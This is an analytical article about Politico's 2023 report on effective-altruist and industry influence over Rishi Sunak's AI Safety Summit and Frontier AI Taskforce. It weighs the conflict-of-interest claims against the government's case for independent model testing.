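# Politico's 2023 report on AI-risk advocates and Rishi Sunak's AI summit plans

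## The report and the change in British AI policy behind it

"How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans" is a September 2023 Politico Europe article by Laurie Clarke. "Doomer" is a usually dismissive label for someone who thinks AI may cause a catastrophe. Sunak was then the British prime minister, and his government was preparing to host the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. It had also recently shifted the focus of a new unit, the Frontier AI Taskforce, to testing the most advanced AI models for dangers.

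This description of the article relies on other publications that cite it, and they repeat little beyond its main charge. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* refers readers to it for further concerns about the Alignment Research Centre (ARC), a non-profit that studies dangers from advanced AI, and about the impact of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's AI agenda. That piece presents an investigation by the Citizens, a journalistic non-profit. The full investigation, *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), lists Clarke's article among its sources on Paul Christiano, who co-founded ARC, and Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparing the summit. Both citations therefore come from the same investigation and count as one. Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile review of the year by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, points to "the reporting on Rishi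 Sunak's AI agenda" as evidence of an "influence operation", without naming Politico in the text.

### The people and the risks in question

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Some effective altruists prioritise risks from advanced AI, while others work on global poverty or animal welfare. The case for prioritising AI rests on ranking causes by how much is at stake, how few people already work on the problem, and how much extra effort would help. According to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, a scholarly study of the movement, the EA organisations GiveWell and Open Philanthropy rated AI safety as having "extremely high importance, high neglectedness and reasonable tractability".

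Open Philanthropy was the largest funder associated with EA and a major funder of AI safety work in this period. Weiss-Blatt puts total EA spending on existential risk from AI since 2014 at half a billion dollars, most of it from Open Philanthropy.

By 2023 the name "effective altruism" had bad associations in Britain. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest donors, had lost his cryptocurrency fortune in November 2022 amid accusations of fraud. The following April, five months before Clarke's article, Tiratelli (2023) attacked the movement's political reach in *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up*.

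An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term is much narrower than "catastrophe". A cyberattack that shut hospitals across the country would be a catastrophe, but humanity would recover. The distinction matters here because much of what British ministers and the Taskforce wrote concerned cyberattacks and biological weapons, which can be dangerous without threatening extinction.

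The official definition of frontier AI, used by the government's science office (GO-Science, 2023), is highly capable general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones. Which models qualify therefore changes as the technology advances. The definition excludes narrow systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, however much harm they do, and much of the dispute over the summit comes from that exclusion.

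### From the white paper to the summit

In March 2023 the government published a white paper on AI regulation that it called "pro-innovation". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a plan that put growth ahead of emerging risks. Existing regulators would apply five general principles to the uses of AI in their own fields, and nobody would regulate the technology itself. The white paper acknowledged foundation models, the general-purpose systems trained on very large data sets that power chatbots such as ChatGPT, but ministers thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on them.

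In April, the government committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, whose stated purpose was to secure "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models". This was mostly industrial policy, meant to give Britain its own capacity in the technology and encourage its wide use. The government also spoke of becoming a standard bearer for AI safety, but it had not yet made studying extreme risks the taskforce's main job.

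On 24 May, Sunak and his technology secretary, Chloe Smith, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Three days later, Punching Up's *The AI White Paper Explained* (2023) reported the meeting under a heading about how the white paper was already out of date. The government's account of the meeting listed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats".

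TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that Sunak surprised the executives by turning from economic opportunity to risk. He reportedly asked why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the declaration came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting, so either Sunak had seen it in advance or the sources confused two separate episodes. TIME's account is therefore better evidence that he pressed the executives on risk than of why he did so.

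The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the one-sentence declaration, which called for making it a global priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI". The signatories included the three company heads and leading scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. The day after the declaration's release, Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, counted more than 350 signatories and still described the British government as "keenly light touch". By 7 June the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, was writing that claims of an existential threat seemed "to have jolted" Sunak into action and that he was quickly changing his position.

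Sunak announced the summit that month. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were then "in a state of panic" after the extinction statement. About three weeks after the Downing Street meeting, Sunak told a London technology conference that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". He also announced that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. TIME reports that his staff had not yet worked out what that access would involve.

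On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of the annual *State of AI* report, to chair the Taskforce. He had publicly warned against a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Ritchie and colleagues list him among the signatories of a March open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built such models. The government's press release on his appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, describes safety research ahead of the summit as "a key focus".

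Not everyone who feared extinction from AI saw the Taskforce as a victory. In *UK PM*, a discussion on LessWrong, a web forum that often covers AI risk, one user thought that "safety" in the funding announcement had little to do with existential risk and called it "mostly straightforward safety-washing". Another replied by citing Hogarth's warning that unregulated AGI could bring the "obsolescence or destruction of the human race". Two commenters are weak evidence of what a community thought, but the exchange suggests that Hogarth's appointment signalled the change of direction more clearly than the money did.

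In July, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published advice to the new unit in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (Clark, 2023). He argued that Britain had "potentially unusual influence" over AI because of its universities, DeepMind's London headquarters and its position between the United States and the European Union.

On 4 September the government published five objectives for the summit:

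- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action
- a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety
- measures that individual organisations should take to increase safety
- areas for joint research, including the evaluation of models and new standards
- a demonstration of how safe development would let people use AI for good

Three days later it renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and announced an advisory board. Ministers said in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a statement of 19 September, that the new name reflected the unit's role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security.

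Sunak's priorities changed between April and September, mostly from late May to mid-June. His regulatory policy changed much less. In the September statement, the government still treated the March white paper as the basis of regulation and promised a fuller response after the summit. It had changed what it studied and what it wanted other countries to discuss, but had imposed no new legal duties on AI companies.

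### What the Taskforce was for

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission, in a progress report of 7 September, as building a research team inside government "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". It reasoned that a model approaching human skill at writing software could make cyberattacks easier, and that one that becomes better at modelling biology could help someone make a weapon. Testing is needed to find out whether a model has reached that point, and if only its maker tests it, the company is judging its own product. The Taskforce therefore saw a need for a neutral tester with its own experts, its own computing power and access to the models.

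The older aims remained. *Frontier AI Taskforce*, a summary by the technology industry's trade body, techUK, lists finding new public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capabilities as aims alongside safety research.

The government modelled the unit on its COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, which had worked with unusual speed and freedom, but the new unit formally sat within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, under the usual Treasury spending controls and the department's conflict-of-interest policy. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. He wrote that when he arrived in June, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years' combined experience, at employers including DeepMind, Microsoft, the Center for AI Safety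 and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit.

The first advisory board had seven members:

| Member | Position in September 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal and pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of ARC; formerly ran a safety research team at OpenAI |
| Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser |
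| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | General practitioner; former chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |
| Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | The prime minister's joint representative for the summit; co-founder of the investment firm Entrepreneur First |

National security officials held three of the board's seven seats, more than any other group. Christiano is the only board member the Citizens describe as deeply involved in EA. Their other main example, the Cambridge researcher David Krueger, was not on the board but helped the Taskforce plan its research before the summit. Yarin Gal, an Oxford machine learning specialist, became research director.

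The Taskforce's outside partners were closer to the world that Clarke's headline evokes. ARC Evals, the part of ARC that tests models, had already examined OpenAI and Anthropic systems before their release for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. It was to work with the Taskforce on risks "just beyond the frontier". The Center for AI Safety, which issued the extinction statement, would connect the Taskforce with the wider scientific community. The Taskforce also planned to work with Redwood Research and the research institute RAND.

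But two of the partners had other concerns. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, worked on the overlap between hacking and frontier models. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical software, led that work. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs ways of governing new technology, joined on secondment to develop tests of models' effects on society. By 30 October the network had grown to 11 organisations, as Hogarth (2023) announced with his second progress report.

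### Three claims in one headline

Clarke's headline combines claims about ties, influence and whether that influence did harm, and a reader can accept any one of them and still doubt the next.

The easiest claim to check is that certain people around the Taskforce and the summit had worked for AI companies, received EA money or belonged to the movement. Employment histories, grant records and the government's own announcements can settle most of it. The phrase "Silicon Valley" blurs the difference between an executive who sells AI models and a researcher who lives on grants from Open Philanthropy. Both may warn of catastrophe, but they have different things to gain, so a past job at OpenAI and a grant from an EA fund are evidence of different interests. Some of the people who warned loudest wanted the companies to stop training larger models altogether.

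Influence is harder to establish, because it depends on what Sunak would have done without these people. The timing fits Clarke's charge, but it also fits other explanations. ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users by early 2023, and Hinton's resignation had put extinction in the daily news. Ritchie and colleagues record that in Parliament, the Conservative MP Damian Collins wanted companies to have to show that their systems were safe, and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones dismissed the white paper's approach as "toothless exhortation". A prime minister who heard all this within a few months might have changed course without a network's help. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence of who proposed what and when, and accounts already differ over who first urged a summit.

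Whether the change was for the worse is partly a question of fact (how likely AI is to cause catastrophic harm, and whether attention to that risk crowded out other work) and partly one of priorities. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly paper on how the public should assess such risks, discusses a *Nature* editorial that called for talk of AI doomsday to give way to discussion of the harms AI was already causing. Someone who agrees with *Nature* could regret the new agenda even if Sunak had arrived at it alone, while someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility could accept everything Clarke reported about ties and influence and still welcome both.

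## The case that a small network narrowed the agenda

In October 2023, between Clarke's article and the summit, the Citizens published the fullest version of the critics' case. They blamed "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy" for the summit's planned focus on a possible catastrophe when AI was already doing harm. Their evidence is mostly the jobs, investments and grants of four people around the Taskforce. Byline Times ran a slightly different version of the investigation, and two of the differences matter.

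### The four people

Paul Christiano has the closest ties to EA. The Citizens report that when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, he worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. They link to the relationship disclosures Open Philanthropy published with the grant. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's Alignment Research Centre, which had taken money from EA funders and was now a partner of the Taskforce. Byline Times adds that Christiano sat on the board of Ought, an AI research organisation that received $5 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX fund in 2022.

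Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021. The investigators asked the technology department whether he still had a financial interest in the company, but the department did not respond. The Taskforce was going to test OpenAI's models, so anyone with a stake in the company could gain or lose from the results.

David Krueger, the Citizens' other example from inside the movement, had studied under Yoshua Bengio at Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded. He had helped the institute win a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy, mentored people for 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, and taken grants from several EA funders. The Citizens ask why the Taskforce did not pick researchers "with a different outlook towards Artificial Intelligence", which is a better question than most of those they raise about money.

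The investigation's concerns about the other two are commercial. Matt Clifford's investment firm, Entrepreneur First, raised £130 million in 2022 from backers who included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders. Both had also invested in the firm in 2017. Clifford was on sabbatical from the firm while he worked on the summit, and Hassabis praised the summit in the government's press release announcing it. These ties are a fair reason to ask for a declaration of interests. But the Citizens describe Clifford as "deep in Google money", and they document only investment by two individuals.

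Bengio's Mila received $10 million from Google in three grants between 2016 and 2022. He also co-founded Element AI, which the software company ServiceNow bought in 2020 for $230 million. ServiceNow agreed to pay $10 million to a group of key employees that included Bengio, and it kept him on as an adviser. The company has worked with the NHS and several government departments. The Citizens name no Taskforce decision that could have helped ServiceNow, so this is the weakest of their findings.

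They also missed the more relevant fact that Bengio had EA funding too. The investigation lists a $2.4 million grant under Krueger's name, but the funder's record, Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017), assigns $1.6 million of it to Bengio and his co-investigators.

### Checking Krueger's grants

Byline Times writes that Krueger "has personally received approximately $2.3M from EA bodies". The Citizens itemise five grants, which add up to $2.34 million. The funders' own pages confirm most of this:

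- $1,000,000 from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, a page from the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, names Krueger among the recipients of a $16.6 million research programme of April 2022. It gives no individual amounts, so this is a probable match.
- $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund's list shows a larger sum, $1,000,000, for Krueger's research group at Cambridge.
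- $250,000 from Open Philanthropy, over four years, to the University of Cambridge for Krueger's machine learning research.
- $200,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on its grants, gives the purpose as PhD students and computing for his new laboratory.
- $10,000 from the EA Foundation Fund. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund*, which lists 46 past grants by the successor fund, names none to Krueger, though a few recipients are anonymous.

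The $120,000 gap in the second item arose because the Long-Term Future Fund had arranged to get back the first $120,000 of whatever the Survival and Flourishing Fund decided to give Krueger. Subtracting that from $1,000,000 leaves $880,000, so the Citizens' total doesn't count the same money twice. The total does leave out a $140,050 grant that Open Philanthropy also recommended to another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for its collaboration with Krueger.

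The arithmetic is correct, but "personally received" is wrong. At least $1.33 million went to Krueger's research group or his university, and the $1,000,000 almost certainly did too, since it came from a programme of research grants. None of the funders' pages describes a payment for his private use. In its own version, The Citizens wrote only that he "received significant funding", so Byline Times seems to have introduced the error.

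Correcting the error does not remove the conflict of interest. Professors need money to hire students and buy computers, so they have a reason to keep funders happy. The Long-Term Future Fund was also open about wanting the laboratory to attract young researchers to AI safety and change how senior ones thought, as well as produce papers.

Krueger's fear of extinction did not come from the money, however. He later told Canadian parliamentarians that he already had this fear when he went to study under Bengio, after discovering deep learning through online lectures in 2012. The grants that can be dated came in 2021 and 2022, and they gave him a larger laboratory and probably a wider audience.

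### A philosophy or an industry

The Citizens merge two accusations. The first is that a philosophy shaped policy, because people who sincerely expect a catastrophe persuaded ministers to prepare for it. The second is that AI companies encourage talk of catastrophe for commercial gain, because it draws attention away from harms they could be held responsible for now, and because strict safety rules would burden small rivals more than themselves. This second accusation is one of regulatory capture, in which public rules or bodies come to serve the industry they are supposed to oversee.

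These accusations imply different behaviour. Sincere believers would be likely to support measures that hurt the companies, such as a halt to training larger models, while allies of the companies would not. Hogarth signed the March letter calling for a pause, which fits the first accusation much better than the second.

Orlowski (2023), in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*, is almost alone in making the ideological charge. Writing in the online magazine Spiked, Orlowski blames "cranky, esoteric fringe ideologies", including EA, and argues that they would have stayed obscure without billionaires' money. The essay's best evidence is the timing. The government's National AI Strategy of September 2021 gave existential risk three paragraphs on the last of its 62 pages, while by June 2023, in Orlowski's account, Clifford was warning that there were two years to save the world.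 But ChatGPT appeared between those dates, so the timing again fits more than one explanation.

Tiratelli had offered more concrete evidence in April 2023, before the change in policy. A Cabinet Office source described a "revolving door" between EA-linked research centres and the civil service. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank founded by two former civil servants, was receiving over £2 million a year, much of it from Tallinn and the American author Sam Harris. A parliamentary group for future generations had received £242,000 from donors including Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund confirms part of this funding, a $171,000 grant from Tallinn in the first half of 2021. So donors close to EA were funding work around Parliament at least two years before the summit.

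The Byline Times version also misdescribes the philosophy it blames. It says that EA "centres on the idea of 'earning to give'", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. EA supporters, as quoted by Orlowski, describe EA as an effort to "find the best ways to help others" and then act on them. Earning to give is one of those ways. In explaining a grant, the Center on Long-Term Risk praises an applicant's "successful earning-to-give career and attempt to transition into direct work", which treats earning to give as one career among others.

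Tiratelli's account is hostile but more accurate. EA began by asking people in rich countries to give away a share of their income, usually 10%, and later turned towards existential risk, which is the part relevant to the Taskforce. Christiano and Krueger worked directly on AI safety, and the investigation does not suggest that either had tried to get rich in order to give money away.

Different critics make the commercial charge. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group, spoke of "a complete industry capture of this conversation" and did not mention EA. Kak worried that a few companies would set the tone and that governments would then pass rules that entrenched them. On this view, a company's call for regulation does not show good faith, because the company may want rules that suit it. This was a forecast in 2023, since Britain had not yet made any such rules.

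On 30 October more than 100 organisations complained in an open letter to Sunak about who would attend the summit. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) announced the letter, which came from that campaign group, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. Computer Weekly lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and Liberty among the signatories. The letter, as quoted by UNI Global Union, calls the summit a "closed-door event" about systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Kate Bell of the TUC said in Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* that AI was already affecting who gets hired and fired, while working people had no place in the discussions.

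This complaint is easier to check than the others because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* reported that the heads of the leading AI companies expected to attend, while charities and other civil society groups would have a very limited presence.

The same article contains evidence that the agenda could change. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the original proposal was "very much about existential risk and biosecurity" but had widened to include misinformation as the government received feedback. Birtwhistle still thought the summit concentrated on models that did not yet exist, but a network in full control of the agenda would have had little reason to let it widen.

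Some critics on the right wanted much the same change to the agenda as the unions did. ConservativeHome criticised the summit for putting "sci-fi narratives" ahead of unemployment and inequality, and cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could put 300 million full-time jobs at risk in Europe and the United States. It also wanted Sunak to promote the white paper's decentralised regulation abroad. Although it attributed the fear of extinction to "proponents in Silicon Valley", it did not allege a network or a conflict of interest. It also accepted that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, two of the Taskforce's central concerns, so the "sci-fi" label fits only part of what it criticised.

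### The argument as critics make it now

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp present the most developed version of the case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. They criticise longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today.

They object to reasoning that multiplies a small probability by an enormous number. A 1% chance of losing a trillion future lives comes to ten billion expected deaths, more than the number of people now alive, and by this reasoning that outweighs any present injustice. Loi and colleagues reply that the 1% is a collection of experts' opinions about something without precedent, not a measured frequency like one from repeated coin tosses. They add that dignity and rights are left out of the calculation because they are hard to quantify.

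They then explain why companies might welcome this reasoning. Profits are safe if AI remains controllable and no longer matter if it does not. Worrying about extinction therefore costs a company little in the near term, while accountability for present harms could cost it a lot. This improves on the Citizens' account because it recognizes that a philosophy's adherents and an industry can support the same agenda for different reasons, without either having bought the other's support.

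Sunak justified his position publicly in a similar way. Computer Weekly reports him saying that existential risk was not something to be "losing sleep over right now", but that the consequences "would be incredibly serious" if it materialised. This may reflect longtermist thinking, but people also reason this way about fire insurance, and the argument does not depend on the interests of future generations.

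The claim that extinction fears place no burden on companies is too strong, since some of the people who held them wanted to stop the companies' most important work for six months. Loi and colleagues' main example of direct influence is American, and they offer no British equivalent. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

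### From ties to influence

People linked by a grant or a former job had the opportunity to influence one another. They have probably met, they may trust each other's judgement, and one may want to stay in the other's favour. But the link does not show who persuaded whom. Open Philanthropy funded Bengio partly because it had already found "significant overlap" between his perspective on AI safety and its own. Krueger's funders also seem to have chosen someone who agreed with them.

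A tie also does not determine what a person will think. Tiratelli attacked EA's place in British politics while disclosing that he had given away income since 2014, as the movement asks. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which published Ritchie and colleagues' history of British AI policy, received $591,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the second half of 2021. That funding is a reason to check their account against others, but it does not make the account false.

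More indirect connections are even weaker evidence, because they could link much of Westminster to effective altruism. For example, Clifford chaired ARIA, a research agency linked to Boris Johnson's former adviser Dominic Cummings, who called himself an "advocate" of effective altruism in 2016.

A record of who proposed the advisory board's members, or a draft of the summit's objectives showing who changed it, would be better evidence. A decision that favoured a member's former employer would be better still. The Citizens produced none of this. The department's silence about its conflict-of-interest policy supports their complaint about openness, but it is not evidence that anyone exerted influence.

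The case is stronger if it doesn't depend on showing who persuaded whom. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund observed that EA philosophy had influenced "a large fraction of people working on AI safety", and it regretted that the field reached so few other AI researchers. Open Philanthropy had chosen Bengio's laboratory partly because he could "help build the talent pipeline". So when the government looked for AI safety specialists in 2023, it was recruiting from a field that a few donors had spent years building. Even officials who hired purely on expertise would have ended up with many people who shared the same funders and ranked the dangers the same way, and they would have been less likely to hire specialists in discrimination or employment. This explains how the agenda could narrow without any lobbying, but only after someone in government had decided to focus on the safety of frontier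 models. The grant records don't show why they made that decision.

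## The case for the Taskforce and the summit

The government publicly explained that decision by saying that only the companies knew enough to test their own models. Hogarth made this argument to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September 2023 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said the Taskforce's core objective was "state capacity", meaning that government should employ people who understand the technology well enough to judge it. He argued that Britain had managed to regulate IVF partly because its universities understood the science, but that in AI some of the most brilliant academics had left for private companies, which now defined the frontier.

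That left companies "marking their own homework". As an example, Hogarth cited OpenAI's summary of its safety tests of GPT-4, then its most advanced model. He thought OpenAI had made "a really earnest effort", but that the technology was too consequential to entrust to a company's good faith.

Matt Clifford developed the argument on 8 November, a week after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. Clifford told MPs that this approach had two limits. The first was that private companies do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them. The second was that OpenAI could wait because it had no significant rival at the time, but would face very large commercial pressure to release its next model early.

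The case for independent testing is the strongest part of the defence because it doesn't depend on any view about extinction. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still want a person outside the company to check whether a model helps hackers. Hogarth's example was the WannaCry ransomware attack, which he said had cost £90 million and shut down processes at more than 80 NHS trusts. Critics who distrust the companies have more reason than most to want independent tests. The argument justifies having a tester, but it doesn't settle whom the government should hire or what they should test for.

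Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who gave evidence alongside Hogarth, supported the Taskforce but disputed that government had lacked expertise. He was "a little annoyed" by that claim after working with government for seven years. He also found it strange that a £100 million unit got so much attention when the main public research funder spent about £7 billion a year, and when £30 million for a new research hub on responsible AI had gone almost unnoticed. If Lawrence was right, ministers had other specialists to call on, which supports the Citizens' complaint that the Taskforce drew on too narrow a range of outlooks.

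### Who was missing from the board

Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, told Hogarth that there was "no ethicist on your advisory board" and nobody from civil society. She pointed out that Mary Warnock, whose report led to Britain's IVF law, was a philosopher, not a biologist. Hogarth, 11 weeks into the job, asked for patience and promised more appointments. He also said that Helen Stokes-Lampard, the general practitioner on the board, could speak for the patient who turns up "having diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT".

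Harding accepted that this answered her question, but she still could not see how a team made up only of AI researchers would build good safeguards. Hogarth, speaking seven weeks before the summit, replied that he was also bringing in national security experts, and that his experience with start-ups had taught him that "focus matters".

Hogarth's best-known defence, that the order of work was "a sequencing challenge", was a reply to Harding, who had asked whether the Taskforce was there to reduce risks rather than create opportunities. Hogarth said it would deal with national security risks first and build capacity in other areas in parallel. So he was mainly explaining why the benefits of AI had to wait, and his answer applies to everyday harms only by extension.

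One way to check a defence based on sequence is to see whether the later steps happen, and one did fairly soon. In February 2024, Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, would lead research on AI's effects on society. The order still mattered, because the summit, where governments would decide what to study together, came before that appointment. The reply about Stokes-Lampard was weak because, although a doctor knows a lot about patients, Harding had asked about ethics and civil society.

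### Hogarth's investments

The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked Hogarth how he was managing his conflicts of interest. He said that he and Sarah Munby, the technology department's most senior official, had gone through every investment he had made and agreed on measures such as selling shares. He added that he was doing the job unpaid and that the sales had been "reasonably expensive". He named no companies in this answer. Another witness at the session, Ben Brooks, was head of public policy at Stability AI, in which Hogarth held shares.

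Hogarth said he would welcome scrutiny, and Stowell wrote to the department for details. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October, confirming that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but declined to publish it because it was "commercially sensitive". She summarised the approach and offered to meet Stowell. She wrote that they "are putting in place" measures for each holding, which suggests some were unfinished four months after Hogarth's appointment and two weeks before the summit.

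The department, known as DSIT, first published DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) on 18 October 2024, 16 months after he took the job. The version of February 2025 allows a comparison with what the public knew at the time of the summit:

| Question | Public by the summit | Public by February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which holdings conflicted with the role? | No | Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI |
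| Had he sold them? | Only that he had agreed to sales | He had sold all but Stability AI, from which he had arranged to gain nothing |
| At what price? | No | At their value in June 2023, when he became chair |
| How much were they worth, and who bought them? | No | No |
| What else did he own? | No | He had declared other holdings to the department, which did not list them |

Fixing the price at June 2023 was a good rule because it prevented him from profiting from any rise in the shares' value after his appointment, including one caused by his work. DSIT also records that he sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company outside the Taskforce's scope. He agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had a stake in. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural but would take no part in its decisions about companies within the Taskforce's scope.

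These arrangements were stricter than anyone outside government could have known in 2023. Hogarth explained the delay by saying that the sales involved commercial organisations and it was better to wait until they were complete. That is a reasonable ground for withholding prices and buyers, but the department could probably have named the four companies without much harm. Parliament and the press had to rely on Munby's assurances while the Taskforce was arranging access to Anthropic's models.

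DSIT took almost as long to publish Clifford's interests. His summit role ended on 2 November 2023, and *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024) first appeared on 10 October 2024. A later update recorded that he had sold shares in Faculty too.

Even full disclosure would have answered only part of the criticism of the Taskforce, because much of it concerned shared beliefs. Selling shares in Anthropic removes a financial reason to favour the company, but it does not change the seller's views on extinction risk.

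### What governments discussed at Bletchley

The critics were right about the plan for the summit. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), focuses on two categories of risk: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. It describes misinformation, bias and mass automation as "best addressed by the existing international processes", such as those at the OECD and the Council of Europe, and by each country's own policies. This division of labour was deliberate, and it was sensible if the other bodies were doing their share.

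The programme was somewhat broader. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) timetable, released on 16 October, had eight roundtables on the first day. Four were about what companies, governments and scientists should do, and four were about risks:

- misuse of frontier AI, including biosecurity and cybersecurity
- unpredictable leaps in what models can do
- loss of control
- the integration of frontier AI into society, including election disruption, bias, crime and inequality

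Clifford relied on the last of these when he told MPs that reports that the summit excluded bias were wrong. He described bias as "a safety risk". The Taskforce's researchers had opened that session with a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the user was working class.

Clifford also rejected the split between short-term and long-term risks. He expected far more powerful models in 2024, so a danger that people called long-term might be a year away. Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared with him, thought the split had been "massively oversold". *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), a paper from the following month, also warned of an "identity-based conflict" between the two groups. But even if both kinds of danger are close, they can still compete for money, experts and ministers' time. Clifford told the MPs that the summit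 had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk", and that countries disagreed about whether bias was a safety issue.

The roundtable summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) make it hard to believe that believers in imminent doom or the companies ran the meeting. The group on loss of control concluded that current models "do not present an existential risk", though it could not rule one out for future models. It also raised the possibility of a pause in some frontier development, which the companies would not have wanted in print. The group on society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, called frontier AI an existential threat to democracy and human rights. It wanted governments to put ordinary citizens on advisory boards, which was close to Harding's point.

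Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of dealing with fairness, bias and privacy, but singled out misuse and loss of control of frontier AI, warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". However, almost all the joint work the signatories agreed on was about frontier AI, so everyday harms got little more than a paragraph of recognition.

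On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies backed safety testing of new models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Clifford denied that this was regulatory capture, arguing that the scrutiny fell on a few very large companies and spared small ones. That is a fair reply to the fear that rules would crush start-ups, but he also conceded that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", and a voluntary promise places little burden on them. Critics gained more reason to doubt his distance from the industry when he later took a job at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

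The division of labour looked weakest when Greg Clark, who chaired the MPs' committee, asked who was handling present harms at home. The government had a standard for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms, but it was voluntary and, by Clark's count, public bodies had published six reports under it in over a year. Mian could not say whether the Electoral Commission had the powers it needed to deal with deepfakes. He said that regulators such as the Information Commissioner were already acting under existing law, and that ministers saw no need yet for an AI bill. Clark was right that nobody had shown that the other regulators were acting, though the Information Commissioner may have been.

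### How outsiders judged the summit

Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the summit "a substantive contribution" to global AI governance in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. The summit included nine countries, among them China, that belonged to none of the main existing forums. But Frank also thought it had prioritised long-term risks. Most of the civil society organisations in town for the summit met at the British Library instead, because they were not invited.

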